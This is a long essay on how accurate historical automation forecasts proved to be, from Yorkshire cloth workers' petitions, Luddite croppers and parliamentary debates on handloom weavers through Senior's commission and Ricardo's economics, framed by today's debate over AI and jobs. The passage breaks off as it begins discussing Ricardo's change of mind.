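# Automation forecasts compared: the workers who resisted machines and the economists who answered them

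## What counts as a forecast, and how to score one

An automation forecast is a prediction about what machines will do to the pay and jobs of the people whose work they take over. Cloth workers in Yorkshire were publishing such predictions by 1786, and economists, employers and politicians have answered with their own ever since. The argument matters again because of artificial intelligence (AI), on which experts in 2026 have no settled view. In May the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than a tenth agreed (Chicago Booth Review, *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, 2026). In July hundreds of economists signed an open letter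 about risks "including large-scale job displacement", quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI’s impacts on economy, jobs*. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by October Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace one worker in eleven, with the layoffs probably not coming until a recession. People on every side of this argument cite the past, usually the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The Luddites and their critics were often predicting different things, so which of them forecast better depends on what each predicted.

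### The terms, with a small example

Automation means machines doing tasks that people did before. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine can take over one of them without eliminating the job. In the current debate, an "exposed occupation" is one in which AI can do or help with many of the tasks. The term doesn't imply that the occupation will disappear. A worker's real wage is what their money wage will buy, and it falls when prices rise faster than pay. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, buildings and land.

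These measures can move in different directions, as a made-up workshop shows. Ten weavers each make 10 yards of cloth a week and earn 18 shillings, and the cloth sells at 2 shillings a yard. Leaving out the cost of yarn, the workshop takes in 200 shillings and pays 180 in wages, a labour share of 90%. The owner then buys looms on which one person can weave 50 yards. If customers still buy 100 yards, two weavers are enough and eight lose their jobs. But if the owner halves the price and customers buy 500 yards, the workshop needs ten people again. Employment is then unchanged, though the ten people at the new looms may not be the ten who worked the old ones. If they still earn 18 shillings, their real wage is slightly higher because cloth is cheaper. However, the labour share has dropped to 36%, because takings have risen to 500 shillings while the wage bill is still 180.

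The optimistic view is the compensation argument, which claims that cheaper goods, new investment and new demand will re-employ the workers whom machines displace. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2025), in *New Technologies and Employment*, trace the name to Marx, who used it for the theory of the classical economists. They describe how it might work: building the machines requires workers, lower prices increase sales, owners reinvest their profits, and displaced workers become worth hiring by accepting lower pay. Each of these effects can fall short. Firms buy a machine only if the labour that went into it costs less than the labour it saves. Prices may not fall where firms face little competition, owners may not reinvest their profits, and workers on lower pay spend less. They leave the overall effect to be settled by evidence, and they think the picture is clearer for new products, which create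 work more directly.

Some evidence strongly supports the economists' argument. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, notes that machines removed 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. For that to happen, people had to buy roughly fifty times as much cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put more weight on new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before a technology and that raises the demand for labour. They find that new tasks were not widespread in Britain until after about 1850, so someone who lost their living in 1815 would have waited about 35 years or more for them.

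### Four questions under one quarrel

When people argue over whether workers were right to fear a machine, they are usually arguing about one of four things:

1. Pay and jobs in the threatened trade. A prediction here is an own-trade forecast if the person making it works in that trade.
2. The later lives of the incumbents, that is, the people already in the trade when the machine arrived.
3. The pay and jobs of workers as a whole over the next few decades. A prediction here is an economy-wide forecast.
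4. The prospects of later generations, who start work when the change is over.

Evidence on one of these is often poor evidence on another. A trade can shrink without hurting anybody much if existing workers stay on and young people stop entering it. It can also keep its numbers while its workers get poorer. The number of English handloom weavers, for example, kept rising until about 1820 as their pay collapsed. Workers who leave a trade drop out of its statistics, whether they go to a better job or the workhouse.

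The plainest of the old forecasts was that machinery would make paupers of the workers. It was right about handloom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 on Acemoglu and Johnson's figures. Yet Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, conclude that the Luddites' fears "were not realized". They argue that the machines replaced only a limited range of human activities and created a need for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and that new products opened new sectors. A displaced weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. This conclusion is about workers in general over the long run, so it can be true even though the weavers were right about themselves.

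Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity, a delay that the economic historian Robert Allen has named Engels' pause. Asked on American radio whether the Luddites had been right, Allen replied that wrecking machines was in their interest and that they were acting rationally. Goldstein and Kestenbaum (2019) broadcast that answer in *When Luddites Attack* alongside an interview with Mokyr. The two historians are mostly answering different questions, though they can sound like opponents.

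The remaining disagreement is about whether the Luddites' children were better off. Goldstein and Kestenbaum told listeners that things did not improve even for them, while Mokyr and colleagues call the end of the cottage trades "by and large a one-generation affair". A boy born in 1811 was 39 in 1850, so if average wages hardly moved until around then, more than half of his working life fell in the bad decades. It is safer to read "later generations" here as people who started work around the middle of the century or after. But average wages are a poor guide to what a particular weaver's son earned if he left the trade early and became a mechanic.

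It also matters whether a forecast predicted lost jobs or low pay. In a short summary of their paper for the LSE, Mokyr and colleagues find little evidence of widespread long-term unemployment in the Industrial Revolution, but think the pessimists had the stronger case on wages.

### Timing, cause and policy

A forecast can be right about the outcome and still deserve little credit, most often because it gives no date. When the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wrote in 1901 that inventions reduce some workers to beggary at first but that "these evils must disappear", he did not say when. Acemoglu and Johnson make the same complaint about the usual modern assurance that productivity growth is ultimately good for workers, because the claim depends on the word "ultimately". A dated prediction can at least be shown to be wrong. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin cited with approval a union leader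 who expected that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force would be needed to produce everything people wanted to buy. In 2025 most of the world's adults were still working. Experts have made similar mistakes. Bessen notes that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working with machine-learning researchers in 2013, judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the day, including accountants and couriers. Three years later, none of them had been completely automated.

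Even forecasts with dates can be hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but could draw no firm conclusion from most of the old ones. A 1972 prediction of a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, but a 1964 prediction of "many menial robot services" by the same year can't be, because "many" is undefined. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who claimed to be 50% sure of each, but a bad one for someone who claimed to be 90% sure.

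Muehlhauser also notes the lack of a baseline, some naive rule such as "the recent trend will continue", for judging how hard a prediction was. A weaver who foresaw ruin in 1795, at the height of the trade's prosperity, would deserve a good deal of credit for predicting against the trend. The same forecast in 1830 would deserve less, because it would only have extended a thirty-year decline.

A forecast should also be scored on the cause it gives. In 1935, during the Great Depression, the American labour economist Ewan Clague wrote that machines would keep displacing workers faster than new jobs absorbed them, and that technological unemployment would remain large. Unemployment did remain large, but in 1939 another government economist, Edna Lonigan, wrote that it had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs. The worry about surplus labour faded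 once growth returned, so Lonigan's doubt about machines looks sounder than Clague's confidence that they were the cause. His forecast gets a point for the outcome and none for the cause.

The Luddites raise the same difficulty. According to an essay in Social Europe, historians see them as victims of a temporary squeeze between rising prices and falling wages, whereas the Luddites blamed the machines. Mokyr and colleagues go further and distinguish three groups within the movement. Around Nottingham, workers objected more to low pay and working practices than to mechanisation itself. In Lancashire, the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Mokyr and colleagues describe only the Yorkshire wool-croppers, who finished cloth by hand, as clearly determined to slow mechanisation. A single verdict on "the Luddite forecast" therefore assumes that three groups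 with different complaints were making one prediction, which is doubtful.

The last test concerns policies that nobody tried. Many of the old predictions were conditional forecasts of what would happen if some other event or policy came about. In May 1808 George Rose asked the House of Commons for leave to bring in a bill to limit the fall in cotton weavers' wages, though Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that he was not convinced a legal minimum was proper. When Lancashire's weavers petitioned for a minimum the following February, Hansard records that the MP Davies Giddy called it "the most ruinous principle which could be adopted in any country". Parliament set no minimum, so Giddy's prediction of ruin cannot be scored. The weavers' implied prediction, that they would sink without a minimum, can be scored because its condition held.

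Forecasters sometimes change the outcome they predicted. Mokyr and colleagues count the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines, among the few cases where political action slowed mechanisation. If a labourer predicted that the machines would soon take his work and then helped to stop them, keeping his work does not by itself make his forecast wrong.

### Who was speaking, and why

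Workers in these disputes rarely set out to make forecasts. They petitioned, struck, bargained through unions and wrote letters. The National Archives' *Record revealed* lists formal petitions, public protests and letters to officials and industrialists among the Luddites' methods, along with machine-breaking. Workers who predicted harm in a petition were also asking for help, so they had a reason to overstate the danger. Acemoglu and Johnson, following the historian Duncan Bythell, grant that the weavers whose petitions led to the parliamentary inquiry of 1835 may have exaggerated, but they trust the general picture because unsympathetic witnesses gave the same account.

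*A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers, 1786*, which two Leeds newspapers printed that June, makes several kinds of claim on one page. The petitioners objected to scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning, and began by counting the jobs lost. Each machine, running night and day, did the work of twenty men and needed eight to mind it, so it put twelve out of work. They reckoned there were 170 machines south-west of Leeds and about as many again elsewhere, which makes some 4,000 men out of work. Adding one apprentice for each man's family brought the figure to 8,000 people. The count is careful to subtract the machine-minders, but it describes losses that had already happened and leaves out any extra spinning or weaving that cheaper wool might bring.

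The petitioners' real forecasts come later in the text. They predict that without help the men will have to live on poor relief from the parish, which is a conditional claim about workers already in the trade. If the men learned a second trade, their families would go short in the meantime, and by the time they finished "another machine may arise" and take that trade too. Employment totals can't settle this, because testing it requires following the same people for years. Finally, the petitioners say depopulation "must be the consequence". That forecast was wrong. By the figures Acemoglu and Johnson cite, the population of Leeds grew from 53,000 in 1801 to 123,000 in 1831.

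The employers replied five years later. In *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants, 1791*, sixty-odd firms declared that earlier machines had cut manual labour in woollens by nearly a third and that each had, despite the alarm, helped to raise wages and increase trade. They conceded that new cloth-dressing machines might "for a Time occasion a Scarcity of Work", and said that if so they would favour resident workmen who had not opposed the scheme. This forecast also had a purpose, since the merchants feared losing business to other towns, and it carried a mild threat. Whether it came true is no test of economic theory.

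Economists therefore need their own column, separate from the manufacturers, ministers and officials who borrowed their arguments. They disagreed about machinery. Thomas Mortimer wrote in 1772 that he wished never to see machines such as saw mills, which would put thousands out of work, while Arthur Hadley observed in 1896 that employment had grown markedly in the industries where machinery had improved most. The distinction between economists and the other groups is not always clear. David Ricardo, who changed his mind about machinery in print in 1821, was by then a member of Parliament.

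### The trades that nobody remembers

Workers who resisted a machine are more likely to be remembered if their trade later disappeared. Few people could name a group, as they can name the Luddites, that fought a machine and then found that it did them no harm. A record compiled from famous cases will therefore make workers' forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Cotton workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779. According to the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, workers made no further attempt to stop the machines, because the growing trade soon absorbed anyone they displaced, with weaving taking up the surplus. We can't tell from this what a spinner of fifty earned in the new work. The Hammonds add that many economists of the day concluded from this one example that machinery would be similarly painless everywhere, but the power loom, which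 came later, was not. Later admirers of the Luddites make the same mistake when they generalise from cases that went badly.

The remedy is to choose the list of trades before looking at how they fared. Bessen does something like this with the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared by 2010, but he attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because newer technology made them obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He also lists occupations that grew after machines took over part of the work, such as cashiers after barcode scanners and paralegals after software that searches legal documents.

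Bessen's count is a strong argument against assuming that an automated occupation will disappear, but disappearance is a strict test. An occupation can lose most of its jobs, or most of its pay, and still appear in the census. Telegraph operators lost their work to a technology, whether or not we call that automation. A count can also go out of date. Bessen's best-known example is bank tellers, whose numbers were still growing when he wrote in 2016, long after cash machines had spread.

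## Petitions and parliamentary debates: what cloth workers predicted and what they were told

Few people remember the hand scribblers of Yorkshire, who prepared wool for spinning, but the croppers, who finished the same cloth after weaving, are famous because some became Luddites. Both groups publicly predicted what machines would do to them, and both got an answer, so together they make a fairer test than the croppers alone.

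### The scribblers' arithmetic, 1786

The scribblers' figure of 4,000 lost jobs, which the Leeds Intelligencer printed in June 1786, assumes that the machines ran day and night. In a twelve-hour shift, by the petitioners' own figures, a machine did ten men's work and needed four men to mind it. If the machines stopped at night, each displaced six men and the total falls to about 2,000, so the petitioners could have given twice the true number without lying.

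By the same figures, four minders did the work of ten hand scribblers, so scribbling could have kept all its workers only if the trade had gone on to prepare two and a half times as much wool. Twenty years later a committee of MPs examined the official returns of cloth from Yorkshire's fulling mills, where workers thickened the cloth after weaving, and printed the totals in the House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806). In 1792, the best year for exports up to then, the county made 190,332 pieces of broad cloth and 150,666 of narrow. In 1805 it made 300,237 of broad and 165,847 of narrow.

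Broad cloth output rose by 58% in thirteen years and narrow cloth output by 10%, so the scribblers were wrong to predict that the country would lose the trade. But both increases were far below the 150% needed to re-employ the displaced men in scribbling, even allowing for some growth between 1786 and 1792 that the committee's totals leave out. If these men found work in cloth, most of them must have been spinning, weaving or finishing the extra pieces.

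William Cunningham, an economic historian writing in the 1900s, doubted that the trade could grow much. In *The Industrial Revolution* he thought it obvious that losing so much hand labour meant a loss of employment. The Yorkshire returns are hard to reconcile with that view, though part of the county's growth may have come at the expense of other places. Cunningham notes that around 1840 the worst distress in the woollen trade was in the West of England, and people were still moving from there to Yorkshire. The petitioners' prediction of depopulation was therefore wrong for Yorkshire, which was gaining people, but it would have been more plausible for Gloucestershire.

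The petitioners were much more accurate in worrying that a machine might take a second trade too. Suppose a scribbler had taken the usual advice in 1786 and apprenticed himself to a cropper, who dressed cloth. The law required seven years, though Cunningham records that the trustees of the Leeds cloth halls had let a custom of five years grow up among the weavers. In October 1791, just over five years after the petition, almost every merchant in Leeds attended a meeting about new cloth-dressing machines. Yet in 1806, by figures that croppers later gave Parliament, Yorkshire still had only five gig mills (machines that raised the nap of the cloth) and 100 pairs of shears driven by machinery. The real change began around 1809, nearly half a working life later than the petitioners had feared.

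### What the merchants expected, 1791

Only some of the claims in the Cloth Merchants of Leeds' broadsheet were predictions. The merchants said that earlier machines had raised wages and trade, which was a claim about the past, and they gave no figures for it. Their claim that workers would now fight to keep the scribbling mill was a conditional forecast, and it came close to being true of Yorkshire's small clothiers. By 1806, according to Cunningham, these clothiers used carding machinery as a matter of course. The MPs found several public mills near every manufacturing village, which prepared a clothier's wool for a fee. But the clothiers were small masters, who gained from cheaper preparation whatever happened to the hand scribblers, so their approval is not evidence of how the scribblers of 1786 had fared.

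The merchants also pointed to cotton, a trade they said machinery had made important within a few years. Wool might do better still, they argued, because it grew at home and almost everyone wore it. They warned that the dressing of cloth would leave Leeds if the town did not adopt the new machines, because firms elsewhere in Yorkshire and in Lancashire, Derbyshire, Cheshire, Wiltshire and Gloucestershire were already ordering them.

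The figures from 1806 count against that warning. Yorkshire's output of cloth rose strongly between 1792 and 1805, when the county had almost no dressing machinery. The officers counted cloth at the fulling mill, before anyone dressed it, so we can't tell from their returns whether Leeds kept its share of the finishing. But the trade as a whole clearly did not need gig mills and shearing frames to grow in those years.

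The merchants wrote that a scarcity of work in cloth dressing would be "contrary to our Expectations". This prediction can be checked against evidence the croppers supplied a quarter of a century later.

### Small masters and factories, 1806

Much of the 1806 committee's report dealt with a different fear, held by the domestic clothiers who made most Yorkshire cloth. These small masters bought wool, made it into cloth at home with their families and a few journeymen, and sold the cloth undressed in public halls. Their witnesses predicted that factories would gradually eliminate the home workshops and turn independent masters into hired men. Many petitioners wanted Parliament to keep and enforce a Tudor limit on the number of looms in one building.

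The MPs replied that these fears were, "at present at least, wholly without foundation". They pointed out that the factories in question made no more than 8,000 pieces a year, which is less than 2% of the county's output in 1805. They added that a merchant who bought in the halls needed much less capital than a factory owner, had no large workforce to watch, and could buy exactly what his customers had ordered. Some large merchants told the committee that they did not plan to build factories, and that many of the men who had built them carried on only because they could not get their money out.

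This forecast was careful by official standards, with a number, a mechanism and a stated limit, and it held for a long time. The journalist Angus Reach toured the district in 1849, and a modern editor's note to his *Letters on the Cloth Districts of Yorkshire* points out that much of the work around Huddersfield and Bradford was still domestic, despite the prevalence of factories. A clothier aged forty in 1806 could reasonably have hoped to work for himself until he died, but his grandson could not count on doing so. The clothiers were right about the direction of change and the MPs about its pace. Their disagreement made little difference to policy, because the committee added that it would not have wanted a law to stop merchants turning to factories even if they had been doing so.

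Cunningham quotes a witness from the inquiries of these years who thought that enforcing the Elizabethan apprenticeship law would put nine-tenths of the workmen out of work. Like Giddy's forecast, this one went untested, because Parliament repealed the old woollen regulations in 1809.

### The croppers, 1809–1817

Croppers were well-paid men who trimmed the raised nap of the cloth with hand shears four feet long and weighing 40 pounds. For legal protection they had relied on a statute from Edward VI's reign that banned gig mills. According to Cunningham, the MPs of 1806 cared mainly about whether gig mills damaged the cloth, and once satisfied that they did not, had no interest in enforcing the ban. The statute did not cover the shearing frame, a new invention that worked the shears by machinery.

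*Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes what happened after the repeal. William Horsfall had put shearing frames into his mill near Huddersfield in 1807, and others followed from 1809. Then trade collapsed, partly because the United States had closed its ports to British ships. The small master dressers could not match the mechanised mills' prices in the depressed market, so they reluctantly bought frames. In February 1812 men with blackened faces began breaking into their workshops. By early April most of the small masters who had bought frames had either taken them down or seen them smashed. But at the large mill at Rawfolds that month, the owner, William Cartwright, and a party of soldiers fired on the attackers from behind a breastwork of flagstones, and two men died of their wounds. Later in April gunmen killed Horsfall on his way home from market.

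Randall notes in passing that the large manufacturers believed the croppers would soon be entirely redundant, and the croppers expected the same. In 1791, employers and workers had disagreed about what machines would do to the workers' own trade. By 1812 they agreed on that, but disagreed about whether the croppers' ruin was a good enough reason to keep the machines out.

Luddites in other counties made other predictions. The stocking-makers around Nottingham objected to "cut-ups", cheap stockings that a knitter cut from a flat piece of cloth and sewed together. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* described such goods as "pregnant with the seeds of destruction", a forecast about quality and customers that was driven by the loss of skilled work. The knitters sought a law to regulate the trade, and their leader, Henson, thought that only "Dr Smith's Disciples", the followers of Adam Smith,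 stood in the way. The House of Lords rejected the bill. In Lancashire and Cheshire, Luddites attacked the power loom. The weavers who took part had seen the threat early, as the machine had only just become profitable for coarse calico. In April 1812 rioters burned a mill at Westhoughton with some 170 steam looms in it, and the owners of another mill announced that they would stop using theirs.

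In February 1817, Lord Lascelles presented a petition from the croppers to Parliament, and Hansard printed it. The petitioners wrote that since 1806 the gig mills in Yorkshire had increased from five to 72 and the machine-driven shears from 100 pairs to 1,462. They had also counted the men in their trade three times. The percentages here are calculated from their figures.

| Date of count | No work | Some work | Full work | Total |
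|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1816 | 1,043 (31%) | 1,380 (41%) | 922 (28%) | 3,345 |
| 28 October 1816 | 1,166 (35%) | 1,352 (40%) | 860 (25%) | 3,378 |
| 3 February 1817 | 1,170 (35%) | 1,445 (43%) | 763 (23%) | 3,378 |

Croppers with some work earned on average no more than five to ten shillings a week. If the counts are roughly accurate, three in four croppers lacked full work, and the merchants' 1791 prediction was badly wrong.

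It is hard to tell whether machines or the slump after the Napoleonic Wars put the croppers out of work. The machine counts span about ten years, but the employment counts cover less than six months, all during the slump, with no count from a good year for comparison. The petitioners themselves wrote of "the present depressed state of trade". If the slump had been the main cause, many of the men should have found work again once it passed, yet Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers* reports that by the 1820s few croppers could find work in the woollen industry. That account gives no numbers, but it fits lasting displacement by machines better than a temporary slump.

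Other parts of the petition were weaker. The croppers insisted that hand dressing was better and cheaper, and that dressing machines would not sell "a single additional piece of cloth". If hand dressing had been cheaper, it is hard to see why masters had bought 1,462 pairs of machine shears, or why the small dressers had been losing business to the mills. The claim about quality had some support. Cunningham cites William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer, who claimed that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 could not stand finishing on a gig mill, though Hirst was also claiming credit for the first cloth that could. The claim about sales supports the croppers' forecast, because if cheaper dressing brings no extra customers, each machine takes work from somebody and none of it returns. Cunningham also saw no hope that the trade would expand.

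The petitioners also predicted that if the machines spread, many thousands would lose their trade and "all work whatever", because no other trade would take them in that slump. The workers did lose their trade, but a sentence about the woollen industry in the 1820s can't show whether they lost all work, because it would not cover a cropper who became a carter or a labourer.

Lascelles had already warned the croppers that Parliament could do nothing about machinery while foreign producers were competing, and little about the laws that stopped skilled workers from emigrating. Henry Brougham, a Whig lawyer, thought any check on machinery both unwise and impossible, but he agreed with the croppers that it was causing severe distress. He said machinery had lately been a source of wealth, but people it displaced in one branch "could not now find employment in other lines". Although he was describing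 the present rather than predicting, he was a supporter of machinery admitting that the compensation argument did not hold in 1817.

### "Temporary distress": the cotton weavers, 1811–1827

Cotton weavers had been asking Parliament for help since before the Luddites. Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* records a committee's June 1811 report on petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley. The MPs accepted that the distress was great and blamed a fall in sales of cotton goods, but they rejected every remedy. They argued that the grounds for limiting machinery would once have been just as strong against the loom itself, and that interfering with wages or trade would worsen the distress "after a very short time". Public money for "persons suffering under temporary distress", they said, would do no good and would raise expectations that nobody could meet.

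"Temporary" was a forecast, and the case against aid depended on it. The committee could reasonably have expected a recovery in 1811. Trade was in a slump, there had been two bad harvests, and the power loom was only just becoming worth buying. But the weavers' trade did not recover, and their real wages kept falling.

By 1823 ministers were talking mostly about the present. In April William Huskisson presented a petition from Manchester's weavers, who blamed machinery for much of their distress. Hansard records two replies. George Philips denied that machinery had hurt them, and Robert Peel, the home secretary, reported after what he called a careful inquiry that weavers could live "in comparative comfort", given the price of food. Neither man predicted anything, so their replies can't be judged as forecasts, but their claims can be checked against wage records.

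A petition from Stockport followed on 30 May, and it did contain a prediction that improvements in machinery threatened to leave a large population with no means of support. Philips answered, in Hansard's account, that wages were highest where machinery was in use. That was quite possibly true, but it didn't address the weavers' complaint. Workers who tended machines could earn more than hand weavers while the same machines drove down hand weavers' pay, in which case the difference in wages would be a sign of the harm to hand weavers. Philips also forecast that a minimum wage would leave the weavers with no work at all for part of the year.

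David Ricardo then disagreed with almost everyone. He said machinery must to some degree harm the working classes, because it could put a great deal of labour on the market without a matching rise in demand. When Philips repeated his point about wages, Ricardo corrected him, saying he meant "the working classes generally", not people in one particular manufacture. This was a gloomier forecast than the weavers had made, since they had spoken only for their own trade. Ricardo still opposed any law against machinery, because foreign rivals would go on using it.

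The official position changed four years later, in 1827, when the Select Committee on Emigration described the state of Lancashire in a passage reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*. The MPs wrote that the cotton trade had at first grown fast enough to absorb nearly all the workers displaced by the power loom. Then a downturn in trade added to the displacement. Now there was "little hope that any revival of trade" would restore the weavers' employment, and other trades were too full to take them. This reversed the forecast of 1811. It was also a more accurate account of the compensation argument than its supporters or critics usually gave, because it recognized that compensation had worked for a while and then failed.

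The committee proposed emigration as the remedy. A relief fund offered £25,000 if others would contribute £50,000, and the combined sum would settle just over 1,200 families, or six to seven thousand people, in North America. In 1835 a supporter of the weavers said that 800,000 people lived by the trade.

### The minimum wage that nobody tried, 1809–1835

The weavers most often asked for a legal minimum wage, and the answer was always a forecast of what would happen if they got one. Giddy called the idea ruinous in 1809, and Hansard records his explanation that it would throw immense numbers of the petitioners "almost perpetually out of employment". Many people with money at stake did not expect this. Cunningham quotes evidence from 1808 that the leading manufacturers of Bolton generally wanted the minimum, that the smaller ones had petitioned for it, and that very few objected. They had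 their own reasons, since a law would have stopped rivals from undercutting them by cutting wages, but they would hardly have asked for it if they had thought it would ruin their trade.

The fullest debate came in 1835, and Hansard records it up to the vote. A committee had recommended regulating weavers' wages, and the MP John Maxwell, who had told the House in 1823 that he once favoured a tax on machines, asked leave to bring in a bill. He quoted a weaver whose weekly wage had bought 281 pounds of flour in 1797 but only 81 in 1834. People told such men to find other work, he said, but the countryside already had too many labourers, and unions in other trades kept weavers out to protect their own pay. Lord Dudley Stuart added that telling weavers their grandchildren or great-grandchildren would be better off was no consolation. John Fielden, who had devised the scheme, also spoke at length,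 but the reporter could not hear him.

Charles Poulett Thomson, the president of the Board of Trade, replied for the government that if the bill passed, the weavers' distress would be "aggravated in a tenfold degree". He argued mostly from principle, while the free-trader John Bowring explained how the bill would fail. If the table of wages set a rate of ten shillings and a starving weaver could find work only at nine, Bowring argued, he would take the nine, and once enough weavers were idle the law would have no effect. If masters did obey it, capital would leave hand weaving for the power loom. The bill would also set district against district, since rates would differ from place to place.

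Nobody ever tested Poulett Thomson's forecast on the people it concerned. The House refused leave for the bill by 129 votes to 41, and British cotton weavers never got their minimum. The nearest thing to a test is the set of earlier experiments that Bowring described:

- In Coventry, masters and men had agreed a table of prices, and a witness said that nobody kept to it for a week.
- In Spitalfields, the London silk district, the law had fixed weavers' rates. For some silks they were about half as high again as Manchester's, and much of the trade moved away before Parliament repealed the acts.
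- In Lyon, the authorities had recently approved a minimum tariff for silk weavers. Masters broke it within a week or gave out no work, the weavers took up arms and seized the town, and the government overthrew the tariff.

These cases are decent evidence that a local minimum was hard to enforce and could drive work elsewhere, but much weaker evidence for a tenfold worsening. The tariffs in Coventry and Lyon collapsed too quickly to show what a settled minimum would do to jobs, and an unenforceable law could not have priced many weavers out of work. In Spitalfields the trade could move to Manchester, which a national minimum would have made harder. Bowring's point about unequal district rates partly answers this, but he was a hostile witness. In 1809 George Rose had told the Commons that the regulation of silk wages by magistrates had proved "so salutary" that it might suit cotton too, and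 in 1835 Coventry's own member voted for the bill. Giddy and Poulett Thomson may have been right, but these cases do not show that they were.

Bowring's other forecast, which the petitioners shared, did come true. He said the hand weaver was already beaten in many kinds of cloth and would "infallibly" have to give up many more. As a warning, he described Dacca, in Bengal, whose weavers had lost their export markets to English cloth. The United States had imported nearly 800,000 pieces of Indian cotton in 1800 and fewer than 4,000 in 1830. By his account, many of the weavers starved and most of the survivors went into farming. He concluded that no wage law could have saved them and that English weavers should leave the trade whenever they fairly could.

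### Senior's commission, 1837–1841

The government's final answer came from a royal commission, this time led by an economist. According to History of Information, the commission dates from 1837, and Nassau Senior, a lawyer and economist, completed its report in 1841. Senior and his fellow commissioners, the banker Samuel Jones Loyd, William Hickson and John Leslie, all signed the *Instructions from the Central Board of the Hand-Loom Weavers' Inquiry Commission* for their assistants in the field.

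Much of the inquiry's evidence was about conditions at the time, and it suggests that hand weaving was not simply dying out. Cunningham reports from this evidence that power looms had enormously expanded cotton weaving, and that comparatively few hand looms were said to have gone out of use altogether. But some of the surviving handwork was in goods for which wages were so low that machinery did not pay. A count of working looms would therefore have made the trade look healthy, even though the weavers' poverty was part of what kept the looms going.

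The commission's evidence also showed, in Cunningham's account, that the distress fell on weavers who worked at home and not on those in factories. Even factory weavers who still used hand looms had little to complain of, and their employers apparently absorbed them when the power loom arrived. Piece rates had also held up in the West of England cloth trade. Bowring had heard in 1835 that many weavers had done better by moving into power-loom mills. He told the House that farm labourers had been moving to districts short of power-loom workers, and he thought it far better for hand weavers to fill those jobs, since they were already half-trained for them.

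The commissioners predicted that the trade had no future worth protecting. "The best friends of the weaver", one wrote, would help him to move to other kinds of work. Cunningham notes that in 1840 it was still doubtful whether a machine could ever weave some kinds of cloth. Looking back, he thought that hand-loom weaving was already doomed by then and that the state was right not to interfere. He believed that helping weavers leave the trade was a matter for individuals and charities.

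## Economic theory: why experts expected displaced workers to recover, and why Ricardo changed his mind

The commissioners who told hand weavers to find other work assumed there would be other work to find. Economists had a more careful argument for expecting this than the version ministers gave in Parliament. But in 1821 David Ricardo, Britain's most eminent economist, wrote that he had been wrong about machinery and that the workers had a case.

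### Five steps and what each assumes

Ricardo had held the compensation argument for years. In 1815 he wrote that nobody still questioned that better machinery tended to raise real wages, and in December 1819 he told the Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". He described this older view at the start of "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. The economist J. R. McCulloch had published a fuller version in the Edinburgh Review in March of that year, and *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) reconstructs it along with his later writing. Combined, Ricardo's and McCulloch's versions of the argument have five steps.

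1. Rivals copy the machine, and competition brings the price down to the new, lower cost. The first user's extra profit lasts only for a time. This assumes that no patent or monopoly keeps rivals out.
2. Customers buy more of the cheaper good, so the trade needs some or all of its workers after all. McCulloch thought this certain for everyday goods such as cottons, because most people were workers who could never afford as much as they wanted. He assumed that sales would rise at least as fast as the price fell.
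3. If sales rise too little, customers have money left over and spend it on something else. Ricardo relied on Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits our desire for food but nothing limits our desire for clothes and furniture. This assumes that nobody leaves the money idle.
4. The employer's capital, which used to pay the workers he dismisses, now pays for the same amount of labour in another line of business. This assumes that the capital still exists in a form that can pay wages.
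5. The workers follow the work. McCulloch allowed for "the lapse of such a period as would permit their transfer", but he did not say how long that was. He assumed that they could learn the new trade and that it would have them.

Ricardo took his example from the stocking trade. If a new machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings but people wanted only twice as many, half the workers would lose their jobs. In his old view the capital that had employed them was "still in being", so its owner would hire the same number of people to make something else. He added in a letter to McCulloch in March 1820 that if machines did push wages down, the next employer would have no reason to buy one, because labour would be cheaper.

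Nassau Senior, who later led the weavers' commission, reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. His *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) defined the general rate of wages as the stock of goods available to workers divided by the number of workers. In Birmingham he had seen a small screw that let one man cut as many corkscrews as sixty had cut before. Because nobody needs sixty times as many corkscrews, he accepted that some corkscrew-makers must have lost their work and that pay in the trade had probably fallen. But the screw had destroyed none of the goods that workers live on, and there were as many workers as before, so he reasoned that wages must have risen by an equal amount somewhere else.

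The arithmetic is correct, but it describes an average. A fifty-year-old corkscrew-maker gains from higher wages in another trade only if he can find work in it. Senior also assumed that every worker ends up employed at some wage, which is much of what the compensation argument has to prove.

### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo's change of mind concerned the fourth step. He came to think that building a machine could use up the capital that paid wages.

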